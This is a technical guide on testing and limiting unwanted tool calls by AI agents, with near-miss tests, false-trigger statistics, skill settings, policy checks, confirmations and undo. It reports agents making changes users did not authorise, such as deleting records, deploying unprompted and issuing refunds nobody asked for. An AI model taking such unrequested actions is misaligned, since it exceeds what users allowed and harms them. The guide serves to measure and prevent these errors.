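*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures harmful actions more directly. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks in simulated office software and specifies which changes the user has authorised for each one. A fixed program checks whether the agent changed anything else. An agent that moved a meeting as requested but also deleted another one would fail.

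On one benchmark, eleven frontier models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Even when they achieved the user's goal, they made unauthorised changes in 12.8% of runs, which a benchmark that checked only the goal would have missed. The rate was highest when the request was ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% in unambiguous tasks that contained another kind of trap. Because the benchmark includes deliberate traps, these figures probably overstate how often agents do this in ordinary work. They also cover more than unneeded calls, since an agent can make an unauthorised change by using the right tool on the wrong record.

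Repeating a call can also cause harm. *UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes between sending a request to a tool, the lasting change the request makes, and the result the user wanted. For example, if the connection fails after an agent sends a payment but before the confirmation arrives, the payment may still have gone through, and trying again would then charge the customer twice. A benchmark that checks only the final answer could pass an agent that tried again and fail one that stopped safely after the first attempt.

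## How to test an agent for unwanted invocations

Published benchmarks can't tell the online shop how often its own agent will issue a refund nobody asked for. That depends on the shop's tools, descriptions and customers, so the shop has to measure it. A developer can do so in these steps:

1. List the tools and skills with side effects, such as those that pay, send, delete, publish or deploy.
2. For each one, write requests that should trigger it and near misses that shouldn't, and note the right response to each.
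3. Replace the real function with a stand-in that records the call and returns a realistic result.
4. Install the full library and the agent's usual instructions, and run each request several times, each time in a fresh session.
5. Log every call and every skill load, including attempts that a permission rule blocked.
6. Calculate the error rates for each tool separately.
7. Repeat the test after any change of model, harness, description or library.

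A stand-in lets the developer run the test hundreds of times without paying anyone. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, NVIDIA's system for testing skills, which can use mock MCP servers as stand-ins. Some skills run commands as they load, so testing them also requires a disposable environment without access to real accounts.

### Near-miss requests

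A near miss is a request that resembles the ones a tool is meant for but needs a different response. These examples are for `issue_refund`:

| Kind of request | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Should trigger | "My kettle arrived broken and I want my money back" | Refund the order |
| Same topic | "How long do refunds take?" | Explain the policy |
| Negated | "Don't refund the kettle, just send me a new lid" | Arrange the lid |
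| Hypothetical | "If I returned the kettle, would I get the full price back?" | Explain the policy |
| Quoted | "I got a text that says 'Reply REFUND for your money'. Is it from you?" | Answer the question |
| Already done | "Thanks for refunding the kettle. When will the money arrive?" | Give the date |

The last request should follow a conversation in which the agent has already issued the refund, so the test can catch a second payment.

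According to Agent Skills, the most valuable negative tests are near misses. For a skill that analyses CSV files (tables stored as plain text), its example is a request for a script that uploads each row of a CSV file to a database. Asking for a Fibonacci function would test nothing, because it is unrelated to the skill. The ACES paper has two negative examples. "What is the capital of France?" has the same weakness as the Fibonacci request, but a question about what the skill does is a good near miss.

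OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* gives an example in which an unwanted invocation would do harm. The skill `setup-demo-app` builds a new demonstration app with the Tailwind styling kit. The near miss, a similar request that should not invoke the skill, is "Add Tailwind styling to my existing React app". An agent that loaded the skill for this request might build a new project instead of changing the existing one.

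The requests that should trigger the tool also need variety. Agent Skills recommends mixing formal and casual wording, typos, and long messages full of file names and background. OpenAI adds requests that name the skill, to check that explicit invocation still works after an edit.

Some requests have no obvious right response. If a customer writes "My kettle arrived broken. What can you do?", the agent could give a refund, send a replacement or ask a question, and the shop has to decide which it wants before it can score the agent. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* advises developers to write down the expected behaviour for every test prompt.

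### How many requests and runs

Agent Skills recommends testing each skill with about 20 requests, 8 to 10 that should trigger it and 8 to 10 that shouldn't, and running each request three times. OpenAI suggests starting with 10 to 20 requests. *Trigger evals*, part of the documentation for the small open-source testing tool agent-exam, calls three to five of each kind a reasonable start. The tool runs each request once by default, but its documentation recommends at least three runs to detect inconsistent triggering.

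These numbers suit a skill that analyses spreadsheets better than one that makes payments. Under the Agent Skills guidelines, a near miss passes if it triggers the skill in less than half of its runs, so one unwanted call in three is a pass. If the agent issued an unwanted refund 20% of the time, it would still pass with probability

$$0.8^3+3\times0.2\times0.8^2\approx0.90$$

The guide is mainly meant to help authors get their skills to trigger, and it advises them to make descriptions "pushy". For a tool with side effects, a single unwanted call should fail the test.

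Detecting rare errors also takes many more runs. In the earlier release example, the agent started an unwanted deployment in 2.7% of runs. A developer would have only a 24% chance of seeing the problem in ten runs, and would need about 110 runs for a 95% chance.

A developer who keeps editing a description until it passes may fit it too closely to the test requests. Agent Skills therefore recommends using about 60% of the requests to guide the edits and the other 40% to compare versions. It also advises against copying keywords from failed requests into the description, and recommends a final check on 5 to 10 new requests. Anthropic's `skill-creator` automates much of this process. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports that triggering improved for five of six public skills, but not by how much.

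### Testing with the full library

An agent's use of skills can get worse as its library grows, even if its success rate doesn't fall. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) gave agents between 5 and 100 skills. As the library grew, the share of skills Codex used that were right for the task fell from 42.3% to 5.9%, while its success rate rose from 35.4% to 42.0%. Some of the other skills may have helped, but a developer who checked only the success rate wouldn't have known that Codex was using them.

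Further evidence shows that an agent can load a skill it doesn't need and still answer correctly, so the test has to count loads directly. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, cites a method that loaded a skill in only 31.5% of cases and had the same accuracy, 0.838, as loading it in all of them. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), giving an agent a plausible but unsuitable skill changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 12 of 199 tasks, and only six of those errors persisted when the tasks were rerun.

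In Claude Code, the size of the library can also change the text the model receives. According to Anthropic, the list of skills has a default budget of 1% of the model's context. If the list is too long, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. A skill's developer probably invokes it often and so tests it with its full description. For a new user with a large library, the list may include only the skill's name, without the exclusions the developer wrote.

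The log also needs a clear definition of a load. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for 20,400 test runs with four coding harnesses, published before the results were collected. It counts a skill as invoked when a tool call returns any of the skill's `SKILL.md` text to the agent or to a second agent it starts. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for loading skills, but Codex reads the file directly, so a log of skill-tool calls alone would miss loads in Codex. For tools with side effects, failed attempts belong in the log too, because they show that the agent tried to act.

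The plan also includes recording the model and harness versions for every run and repeating the whole set of runs if either changes. Changing the model can greatly affect how often an agent triggers skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested two models with the same harness and skills. GPT-5.5 triggered skills in all 40 audits, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro triggered none.

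After adding a skill, the developer should also rerun the tests for existing skills, since the new one may compete with them for requests.

### False-trigger rate, recall and precision

Three rates describe the results for one skill, starting with the false-trigger rate:

$$\text{false-trigger rate}=\frac{\text{wrong invocations}}{\text{requests that don't need the skill}}$$

Recall and precision are defined as they were for the International Tool Calling dataset, but here they cover invocations of a single skill. Recall is the share of requests needing the skill that actually trigger it, and precision is the share of the skill's invocations that are correct.

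Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 need the skill. It has a recall of 95% and a false-trigger rate of 2%.

| | Agent invokes the skill | Agent doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request needs the skill | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Request doesn't need it | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Precision is 95 ÷ 293, or 32%, so about two in three invocations are wrong. A false-trigger rate of 2% causes this many errors because requests that should not trigger an invocation outnumber those that should by 99 to 1. For 90% precision at the same recall, the false-trigger rate would have to be about 0.1%.

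Precision measured in a balanced test can be very misleading. With 100 requests of each kind and the same two rates, the agent would make 95 correct invocations and 2 unwanted ones, for a precision of 98%. A developer should therefore calculate precision from the mix of requests the agent receives in use.

The false-trigger rate also depends on the mix of requests, because near misses are harder than most. Suppose 5% of the 9,900 requests that don't need the skill are near misses, and the agent wrongly invokes the skill on 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. That makes about 108 wrong invocations, or an overall false-trigger rate of 1.1%. A test using only near misses would give a rate of 20%. Near misses are good for finding faults, but estimating the rate in use also requires a random sample of ordinary requests.

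A single combined score doesn't distinguish missed calls from unneeded ones. In August 2026, NVIDIA published results for more than 300 of its own skills, using one score for whether a skill loads when relevant and stays unloaded otherwise. The average was 82 out of 100 with the skills installed, and the lost points could come from either error or both. NVIDIA also ran 85% of the skills only once per task and didn't report confidence intervals.

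### What a clean test proves

If the true false-trigger rate is $p$, the chance of no false triggers in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, known as the upper 95% bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a false trigger | Upper 95% bound | Unwanted calls per 10,000 requests |
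|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | Up to about 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Up to about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to about 10 |

An agent that makes no unwanted calls in 300 trials might also make none in 10,000 requests, but the test can't rule out 100.

The same formula works for missed calls. Before their main experiment, Lee, Lulla and colleagues require Claude Code to make 60 invocations in 60 trials, which puts the lower bound on the invocation rate just above 95%. In their cost pilot, the median session cost between 5 and 15 cents, depending on the model and harness. At those prices, 300 trials would cost roughly $16 to $46, and 3,000 would cost $160 to $460. Stopping each trial once the agent has chosen would reduce the cost.

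Repeating a test until it comes out clean weakens the result. If the true rate of unwanted invocations is 1%, a test of 300 trials comes out clean about 5% of the time. A developer who runs it five times, making small edits in between that have no effect, has a 22% chance of at least one clean result. For the same reason, Lee, Lulla and colleagues plan to run 60 new trials of each task after approving the tasks. They will also report the approval trials, but will use the new ones as the baseline for later comparisons.

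The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the developer reaches 300 trials by running 30 different requests ten times each. The repeats show how consistently the agent handles those 30 requests, but not how it would handle others. If each request either always triggered the tool or never did, the repeats would add no information, and the test would amount to 30 trials, with an upper bound of 9.5%. Real agents are usually somewhere in between, so a developer who wants to estimate the overall rate should add new requests before adding repeats. Requests from one author may also resemble each other, a bias that agent-exam warns about.

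### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose the coding agent in the earlier release example takes "Great, send it out" as an order to deploy the website, when the programmer wanted it to send the summary. The project has one `deploy` skill in its top-level folder and another in the website's folder.

The developer can first replay the conversation unchanged to measure how often the deployment happens. They can then remove one thing at a time, restoring each one before removing the next.

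| Removed | If the deployments stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| The `deploy` skill the agent used | Its description or instructions contributed | The agent can reach the same result another way, such as through the other skill or the shell |
| The other `deploy` skill | The two skills interact | The failure doesn't depend on the competitor |
| The earlier conversation | Something in it contributed, such as the words "ready for release" | The request and the library are enough to cause the failure |

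In this case, one mistaken choice can load both skills. If Claude invokes plain `deploy`, Claude Code loads the top-level skill and adds an instruction to invoke any version whose folder contains the files Claude is working on.

The developer can remove a skill in Claude Code without editing its files by setting it to `off` under `skillOverrides`, or by using the `/plugin` menu if the skill came from a plugin. Each run needs a fresh session, because instructions already loaded stay in the conversation. If removing the whole conversation stops the failure, restoring half of it at a time will narrow down the cause.

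Another way to look for a competitor is to test a skill alone and then alongside a fixed group of others, as ACES does. If a near miss triggers the skill only in the group, another skill is probably involved.

Yohannan found the CircleCI fault by comparing three ways of setting up the same kind of project: with the command-line program alone, with Claude but no plugin, and with Claude and the plugin. Only the plugin session sent her to the nonexistent page.

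These comparisons need enough runs to rule out chance. Lee, Lulla and colleagues calculate that with ten runs per condition, two rates must differ by at least 40 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the agent deployed in 3 of 10 runs before a change and in none of 10 afterwards, the change may have made no difference. A drop from 6 of 20 runs to none of 20 is stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reports the same problem in SkillsBench, where skills appeared to do harm in fewer cases than random variation alone would produce.

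### What to log after release

Tests before release can't cover every library the agent will have. Users install their own skills, outside servers change their tools, and a harness update can add new instructions. Customers also phrase requests in ways the developer didn't think of. The developer therefore needs a record of what happens in use:

- The request and the conversation before it.
- The names and descriptions as the model received them, and any shortlist.
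- Each call or load, with its arguments, and whether the user asked for it by name.
- Any request for permission and the user's answer.
- What the call changed.
- The versions of the model, harness and library.
- What the user did next, such as cancelling, undoing the change or repeating the request.

The user's next message can reveal problems that the tool log doesn't. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined a deployed agent that had, among other faults, applied a file-summary template 93 times when the user hadn't uploaded a file. Of 107 sessions reviewed in detail, 55 had a problem, but checks on the agent's execution flagged only six of them. Users repeated their request after 51.5% of failed turns, compared with 12.6% of successful ones. These figures come from one agent and cover many kinds of failure, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

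Precision is fairly easy to estimate from such a log. In the example with 10,000 requests, the developer could review all 293 invocations, or a random 100 of them for an estimate within about 9 percentage points. Missed calls are much harder to find, because only 5 of the 9,707 requests without an invocation needed one. A random sample of 200 would probably include none of them. Searching for requests that mention refunds, or that customers had to repeat, is more efficient, but it can miss cases with unusual wording.

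OpenAI recommends turning each real failure into a new test. The developer should keep those tests separate from the random sample used to estimate error rates, because difficult requests are much more common among past failures than in normal use.

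## How to limit automatic invocation

If tests show that an agent issues refunds nobody asked for, the developer can rewrite the refund tool's description. That makes the error rarer but doesn't eliminate it, because the model still decides when to call the tool. The developer can also take that decision away from the model, offer the tool in fewer situations, or check each call before it runs.

### Manual-only skills

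In Claude Code, the line `disable-model-invocation: true` at the top of a `SKILL.md` file makes a skill run only when the user invokes it by name. Anthropic recommends this for skills that have side effects or whose timing the user wants to control, such as `/commit`, `/send-slack-message` and `/deploy`, so that Claude doesn't start a deployment just because the code looks ready.

When a skill is set to manual-only, Claude Code leaves the skill's description out of the model's context, so the model has nothing to match a request against. The setting also stops scheduled tasks from running the skill and Claude Code from loading it into a second agent in advance.

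Manual-only use also suits slow or expensive skills, such as `/verify` and `/code-review`, which Anthropic withdrew from automatic use for that reason.

Codex has an equivalent setting. Microsoft's *Use Agent Skills in VS Code* describes one for GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant in the VS Code editor.

| System | Setting for manual-only use | Where the author puts it | How the user starts the skill |
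|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `disable-model-invocation: true` | `SKILL.md` | `/deploy` |
| Copilot in VS Code | `disable-model-invocation: true` | `SKILL.md` | `/deploy` |
| Codex | `allow_implicit_invocation: false` | `agents/openai.yaml`, a separate file in the skill's folder | `$deploy` |

All three systems allow automatic invocation unless the author changes the setting. Claude Code and Copilot also have a setting, `user-invocable: false`, that is easy to confuse with this one. It hides a skill from the user's menu but still lets the model load it, so an author who uses it to block automatic invocation instead creates a skill that only the model can start.

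The restriction may be lost when somebody copies the skill to another system. The open standard for skills has six fields, and `disable-model-invocation` isn't one of them. If an author uploads a skill containing that line to claude.ai, the upload fails with an error. Deleting the line fixes the error but also removes the restriction from the uploaded copy. Codex has its own setting in a separate file, so an author who wants a skill to be manual-only in both Codex and Claude Code should set both.

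Claude Code's `skillOverrides` setting lets users turn off skills they didn't write or make them manual-only. It wouldn't have stopped Yohannan's forgotten onboarding skill, because that came from a plugin and the setting doesn't affect plugins.

A developer can do the same with an ordinary tool by not giving it to the model. The online shop could leave `issue_refund` out of the agent's library and put a refund button in the chat window. The agent could still explain the refund policy and point to the button.

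Making a skill manual-only prevents the agent from selecting it wrongly or calling it when it isn't needed, including in cases nobody thought to test. However, the agent can no longer start the skill for a user who needs it but doesn't know it exists. The restriction also applies only to the skill, so the model may still be able to perform the same action through the shell.

### Offering a tool in fewer situations

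Some skills are useful automatically, but only in part of a project. Claude Code's `paths` field limits automatic loading to times when Claude is working with matching files. An author could restrict the website's `deploy` skill like this:

```
paths: apps/web/**
```

Claude would then not load the skill on its own while working on the company's payroll software, for example. But it could still load the skill when a programmer asks for a typo fix on the website, because a matching file is open then too. The condition limits where Claude can load the skill but doesn't test whether the user wants a deployment, so it does little to prevent errors of timing. It may also cause missed calls, such as when the programmer starts a session with "deploy the website" and Claude hasn't opened any files yet.

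A skill can also limit which other tools Claude can call. Its `disallowed-tools` field removes the listed tools while the skill is active, until the user's next message. A skill for summarising customer complaints could remove the email tool, so that Claude can't reply to a customer halfway through the summary.

Uninstalling unused tools is simpler still. *HumanMCP* compared libraries of different sizes, using 500 requests for each model and size:

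| Model | Right tool, 10 tools | Right tool, 50 tools | Right tool, 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

All three are small models from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may lose less than *HumanMCP* (2026) found. But Anthropic's current documentation still says that Claude gets worse at choosing tools once it has 30 to 50 of them. In Codex, a very large skill library can also cause missed calls directly, because OpenAI caps the initial skill list at about 2% of the model's context. Codex shortens the descriptions first, and if that isn't enough, it may leave some skills off the list.

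Removing a tool nobody uses does almost no harm. It is harder to decide whether to remove a tool that people need twice a year, such as one for restoring a backup, because the agent's failure to call it when needed could be serious.

### Removing skills that can't run

A skill can match a request and still be impossible to carry out. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) gives the example of three customers who each write, "I want to connect a domain." One already has a domain (a web address) connected, one is on a free plan that doesn't include the feature, and one doesn't own the site. The skill `connect_domain` is relevant to all three requests but would stop before finishing any of them.

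The paper describes Helpmate, the customer-care assistant at the website-building company Wix. It chooses among ten skills related to domains in three stages:

1. A topic matcher decides whether the message is about domains. If it is, all ten skills become candidates.
2. An ordinary program reads the customer's account data and removes every skill that couldn't finish.
3. The model receives the remaining descriptions. It can start a skill, answer from Wix's knowledge base or ask a question.

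The program in stage 2 doesn't need training or labelled examples, because each skill already contains conditions that make it stop, such as a missing subscription. The program checks the same conditions earlier. If $C(m)$ is the set of candidates for message $m$, and $E_s(x)$ is true when skill $s$ would stop given the account data $x$, the model receives

$$V(m)=\{s\in C(m):\neg E_s(x)\}$$

that is, the candidates for which no stopping condition holds. Ashkenazi and colleagues measured the effect on 756,641 messages between June 9 and July 10, 2026, counting one pair for each skill that could accompany a message:

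| Stage | Pairs of skill and message left | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All ten skills with every message | 7,566,410 | 100% |
| After topic matching | 1,749,270 | 23.1% |
| After the account check | 709,808 | 9.4% |

For an average message about domains, the account check removed about six of the ten skills. The removal rate for individual skills ranged from 28% to 94%.

To see whether the model would have chosen badly from the longer list, the researchers replayed 1,000 conversations with all ten skills visible. In 78 of them, the model selected a skill that the check would have removed. The researchers had picked conversations in which at least one relevant skill couldn't run, so the rate across all of Wix's conversations would be lower than 7.8%. They also replayed each conversation only once and didn't run the selected skills, so the result doesn't show how much trouble these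 choices would have caused customers.

The check removes only skills that would have stopped anyway, so most of them would probably have caused little harm. It mainly saves customers from skills that start but can't finish. It could prevent damage if a skill changes something before it reaches the condition that stops it. It doesn't block a skill that can run when the customer doesn't want it to.

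However, a developer can add their own conditions for hiding a tool. The shop could hide `issue_refund` once an order has been refunded, so that a customer who writes "Thanks for refunding the kettle" doesn't trigger a second payment. A software team could hide `deploy` during a release freeze, provided someone has recorded the freeze where the program can check it.

Such a check has to match the skill. If Wix starts offering domains on its free plan and changes only the skill, the check will keep hiding `connect_domain` from customers who could now use it, causing missed calls. Ashkenazi and colleagues recommend testing the check and the skill against the same sample accounts before each release. The developer also has to decide whether to show the tool when the account data is unavailable. Hiding a payment tool is usually safer, but it may be better to show a search tool.

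Hiding a skill also doesn't enforce permissions. According to Wix's paper, hiding can't replace access control or a final check of the transaction, since account data may change after the model receives the list.

### Searching for tools on demand

With hundreds of tools, a developer may not be able to write a condition for each. The developer can instead let the model search for tools by keyword, as with Anthropic's Tool Search Tool, released in November 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which more than 50 tools took up about 72,000 tokens before any work began. With tool search, the search tool and the few tools it found took up about 3,500 tokens.

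Accuracy also rose in Anthropic's internal tests on MCP tasks, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic didn't say how many tools or tasks the tests included.

Other companies got much lower figures on large libraries. Arcade.dev, which sells a competing product, and Stacklok, which offers one free, tested the beta version of Anthropic's tool. Microsoft tested its own search feature in *Tool search: Finding the right tool at the right time*.

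| Tester | Search tested | Tools | What the tester measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade.dev | Anthropic's | 4,027 | Whether the right tool was in the results | 56% with patterns, 64% with BM25 |
| Stacklok | Anthropic's | 2,792 | Whether the model chose the right tool | 30% to 34% |
| Stacklok | Its own | 2,792 | Whether the model chose the right tool | 94% |
| Microsoft | Its own | Over 44,000 | Share of the right tools in the top ten results | 40% to 46%, depending on the category |

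Arcade.dev tested only the search, while Anthropic reported overall accuracy, so their results don't contradict each other. But an agent that can't find a tool usually can't do a task that requires it, so Opus 4.5's searches must have found the right tool in nearly all of the 88% of tasks it completed. Anthropic's library was probably smaller or easier to search than Arcade.dev's, so Anthropic's results are a poor guide to libraries with thousands of tools.

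Arcade.dev's test also used only 25 tasks, so a score of 64% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 80%. In one of the failures, the search returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` instead of `Youtube_SearchVideos`, though the tool it returned would probably have served the user just as well. Other failures were clearer, such as not finding `Slack_SendMessage` for a request to post a message in Slack.

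Stacklok's test is larger but has the same weakness in its answer key. A language model wrote one request for each tool, and only that tool counted as correct. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) argues that such keys understate how well search works, and compares scores on one with scores on a key that accepts several equivalent tools. But the strict key can't explain most of the gap in Stacklok's test, because Stacklok's own search scored 94% with the same requests and key.

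Stacklok attributes that gap mainly to the search results, which included the right tool 98% of the time with its own search and 48% with Anthropic's. But when the right tool was in the results, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it about 96% of the time with Stacklok's search (94 ÷ 98) and only 71% with Anthropic's (34 ÷ 48). If it had chosen the tool 96% of the time with both, Anthropic's search would have scored about 46% instead of 34%, so about 12 of the 60 points come from something other than whether the search found the tool.

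Stacklok's product combines keywords with embeddings, but keyword search alone can outperform embeddings alone. In *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026), the keyword search method BM25 ranked tools slightly better than plain embeddings in a library of 2,413 tools. The requests in that test shared many words with the tools' descriptions, which real requests may not.

Better descriptions can greatly improve accuracy. Microsoft lets developers attach search terms to a tool without sending those terms to the model. For a tool called `execute_query`, these terms might include "dashboard", "reporting" and "warehouse". Adding them raised overall accuracy by about 55%, to within about 4% of the accuracy when the model could see every tool. If both figures are relative, accuracy with the original descriptions was about 62% of that level. Even with the added terms, search in Microsoft's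 test saved tokens but slightly lowered accuracy, whereas Anthropic's search saved tokens and raised accuracy.

Model strength may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's older model gained 25 points from tool search and its newer one gained 9. Stacklok found the same pattern when it compared its own search product with showing every tool. With search, the small open model gpt-oss-20B rose from 38% to 69.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 94.6% to 93.4%. A model that already chooses well from a long list has less to gain from a shorter one, and the search can still leave out a tool it needs.

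A more recent approach is to search several times as a task develops. In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), the BRIA system did better on two benchmarks than a single search that returned 500 tools, and used fewer input tokens. The researchers didn't test Anthropic's tool, and neither Arcade.dev nor Stacklok tested it with the current Claude models, which may write better searches.

Tool search is already common in coding agents. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, Claude Code initially loads only a core subset of its 43 tools, and Codex defers loading MCP tools by default. Another agent, Hermes, switches to search once the definitions of its MCP and plugin tools would fill more than 10% of the context.

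Tool search mainly reduces wrong selections by keeping distractors out of the context, as hierarchical routing does. However, it causes missed calls when the search fails, and each search takes time. In Stacklok's test, the average request took 12 to 14 seconds. Anthropic therefore recommends always keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded. Microsoft's version automatically chooses which tools to keep loaded based on each user's past calls, so two customers of the same agent may start with different tools. Developers should therefore test with both a new account and a well-used one.

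Tool search does little to prevent unneeded calls. Using When2Tool's probe or training a model to skip skills addresses them more directly. Tool search is also a weak safeguard for risky tools, since a search for "refund" may well return `issue_refund` even if the customer only asked about the policy.

### Checking the call itself

Once the model has written a call, the harness has information that it didn't have before, namely the arguments. A policy check is ordinary code that examines them before anything runs. For `issue_refund`, it could require that:

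- the order exists and belongs to the customer in the conversation;
- the shop has delivered it and hasn't already refunded it;
- the amount is no more than the customer paid;
- the total refunded to this customer this month is below a limit.

These rules would stop a refund for an invented order number, or to someone other than the buyer, however persuasive the message. But they would allow a refund if a customer with a broken kettle asked "Could I get a refund?" only to learn about their options, because a policy check can establish that a payment is allowed but not that the customer asked for it.

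Permission rules are a simpler way to limit automatic invocation. In Claude Code, a user can deny the `deploy` skill with `Skill(deploy *)`, or all skills with `Skill`. These rules are predictable, but each covers only what it names. Denying the `deploy` skill doesn't block a deployment command run in the shell, which needs its own rule.

Commands embedded in a skill need a separate control because they run before Claude reads the skill. The setting `disableSkillShellExecution` turns them off for skills from users, projects and plugins, even when the commands are useful. For example, `summarize-changes` would no longer receive the list of changes it is supposed to summarise.

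A developer should also limit how many calls one mistake can cause. Anthropic lets Claude write a short program that calls tools in a loop, which is an efficient way to fetch the expenses of 20 employees. If the program calls `issue_refund`, however, a faulty loop could request hundreds of payments. These programs can call a tool only if the developer opts in through the `allowed_callers` setting, and Anthropic suggests opting in for operations that can run in parallel or are safe to repeat. The developer should not opt in for a refund tool that pays again each time it runs. A daily limit enforced by the payment system would also cap the damage from calls Claude makes directly.

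### Asking the user

Asking the user to confirm a call can catch mistakes that a policy check can't, because the user knows what they want. Confirmation works best when the request states what the call will do. "Refund £34.99 for order 1182 to the card ending 4410?" lets a customer check the amount, order and card, all of which "Allow `issue_refund`?" leaves out. The harness should write this text from the actual arguments, because if the model writes it, the customer may approve a description that doesn't match the call.

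Asking the user for confirmation can prevent unneeded calls, wrong selections and badly timed calls. It can't prevent missed calls, because the agent never asks about a tool it overlooks. It also fails when the user is mistaken, like the programmer who missed the meeting about releases, or approves without reading.

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing too many. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls a day, ten of which are payments, and one of those payments is unwanted. If the harness asks about every call, the right answer is "yes" 199 times out of 200, and at ten seconds per request, approvals take 33 minutes a day. Many people would start clicking "yes" automatically. If the harness asks only about payments, the user can review all ten requests in under two minutes, and one of them should be refused.

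| What the harness asks about | Requests a day | Time at 10 seconds each | Assumed chance of catching the mistake | Unwanted payments in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 200 | 33 minutes | 50% | 50 |
| Payments only | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 90% | 10 |

The result depends on the chances of catching the mistake, which are invented. The tests of tool search and Wix's replay didn't involve people approving calls, so they don't show how quickly attention declines. A developer can measure this for their own agent by adding a few obviously wrong calls to a trial with stand-in tools and counting how many the users approve. If users approve most of them, the confirmation step gives the developer false confidence.

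Approving a group of actions in advance reduces the number of permission requests, but it moves the risk to an earlier decision. When a project contains skills that pre-approve their own tools, Claude Code applies those approvals once the user accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder. Anthropic advises reviewing the skills first. A user who clicks through the dialog to start work may approve far more than they would have one call at a time.

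### Making mistakes reversible

If a user can undo a mistaken call, the agent can act without asking as often. A developer can sometimes change a tool so that this is possible:

- An email tool saves a draft, and the user sends it.
- A deletion tool moves files to a folder that the system empties after 30 days.
- A deployment tool releases to a private preview, and a separate manual-only skill makes it public.
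- A refund tool waits an hour before sending the money, so that the customer or the shop can cancel.

Delaying an action doesn't reduce the number of unwanted calls, and it helps only if somebody notices them in time. An hour's delay on a refund is nearly useless unless the customer receives a message about the refund straight away. The delay also slows down wanted refunds.

The developer has to test the undo function as carefully as the tool. Claude Code's `/rewind`, for example, doesn't undo edits made by skills that run in the background. There are also effects that no undo function can reverse. A shop can delete a mistaken post from its website, but customers may already have read it.

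### Matching measures to tools

How many of these measures a tool needs depends mostly on what an unwanted call would do. A tool that only reads data can still expose private information or run up a bill, and a developer should then treat it more like a tool that writes data.

| Measure | Tools that read, such as an order search | Tools that write but can undo it, such as a file editor | Tools that act irreversibly, such as an immediate payment |
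|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic invocation | Yes | Yes, if the user can see the change | Only with a policy check and confirmation |
| Manual-only use | If the tool is slow or expensive | If the timing matters | By default, where users can be expected to start it themselves |
| Path conditions and fewer tools | To reduce wrong selections | To keep changes in the right part of a project | Helpful, but not enough alone |
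| Hiding tools that can't run | To avoid dead ends | To avoid half-finished changes | Yes, with a second check just before the action |
| Tool search | For large libraries | For large libraries | To save context, not as a safeguard |
| Policy check on the call | For private data | To limit what the tool can change | Always |
| Confirmation | Rarely | For large or unusual changes | For every call, with the amount and recipient |
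| Undo or delay | Not needed | Always | A draft stage or waiting period, where possible |
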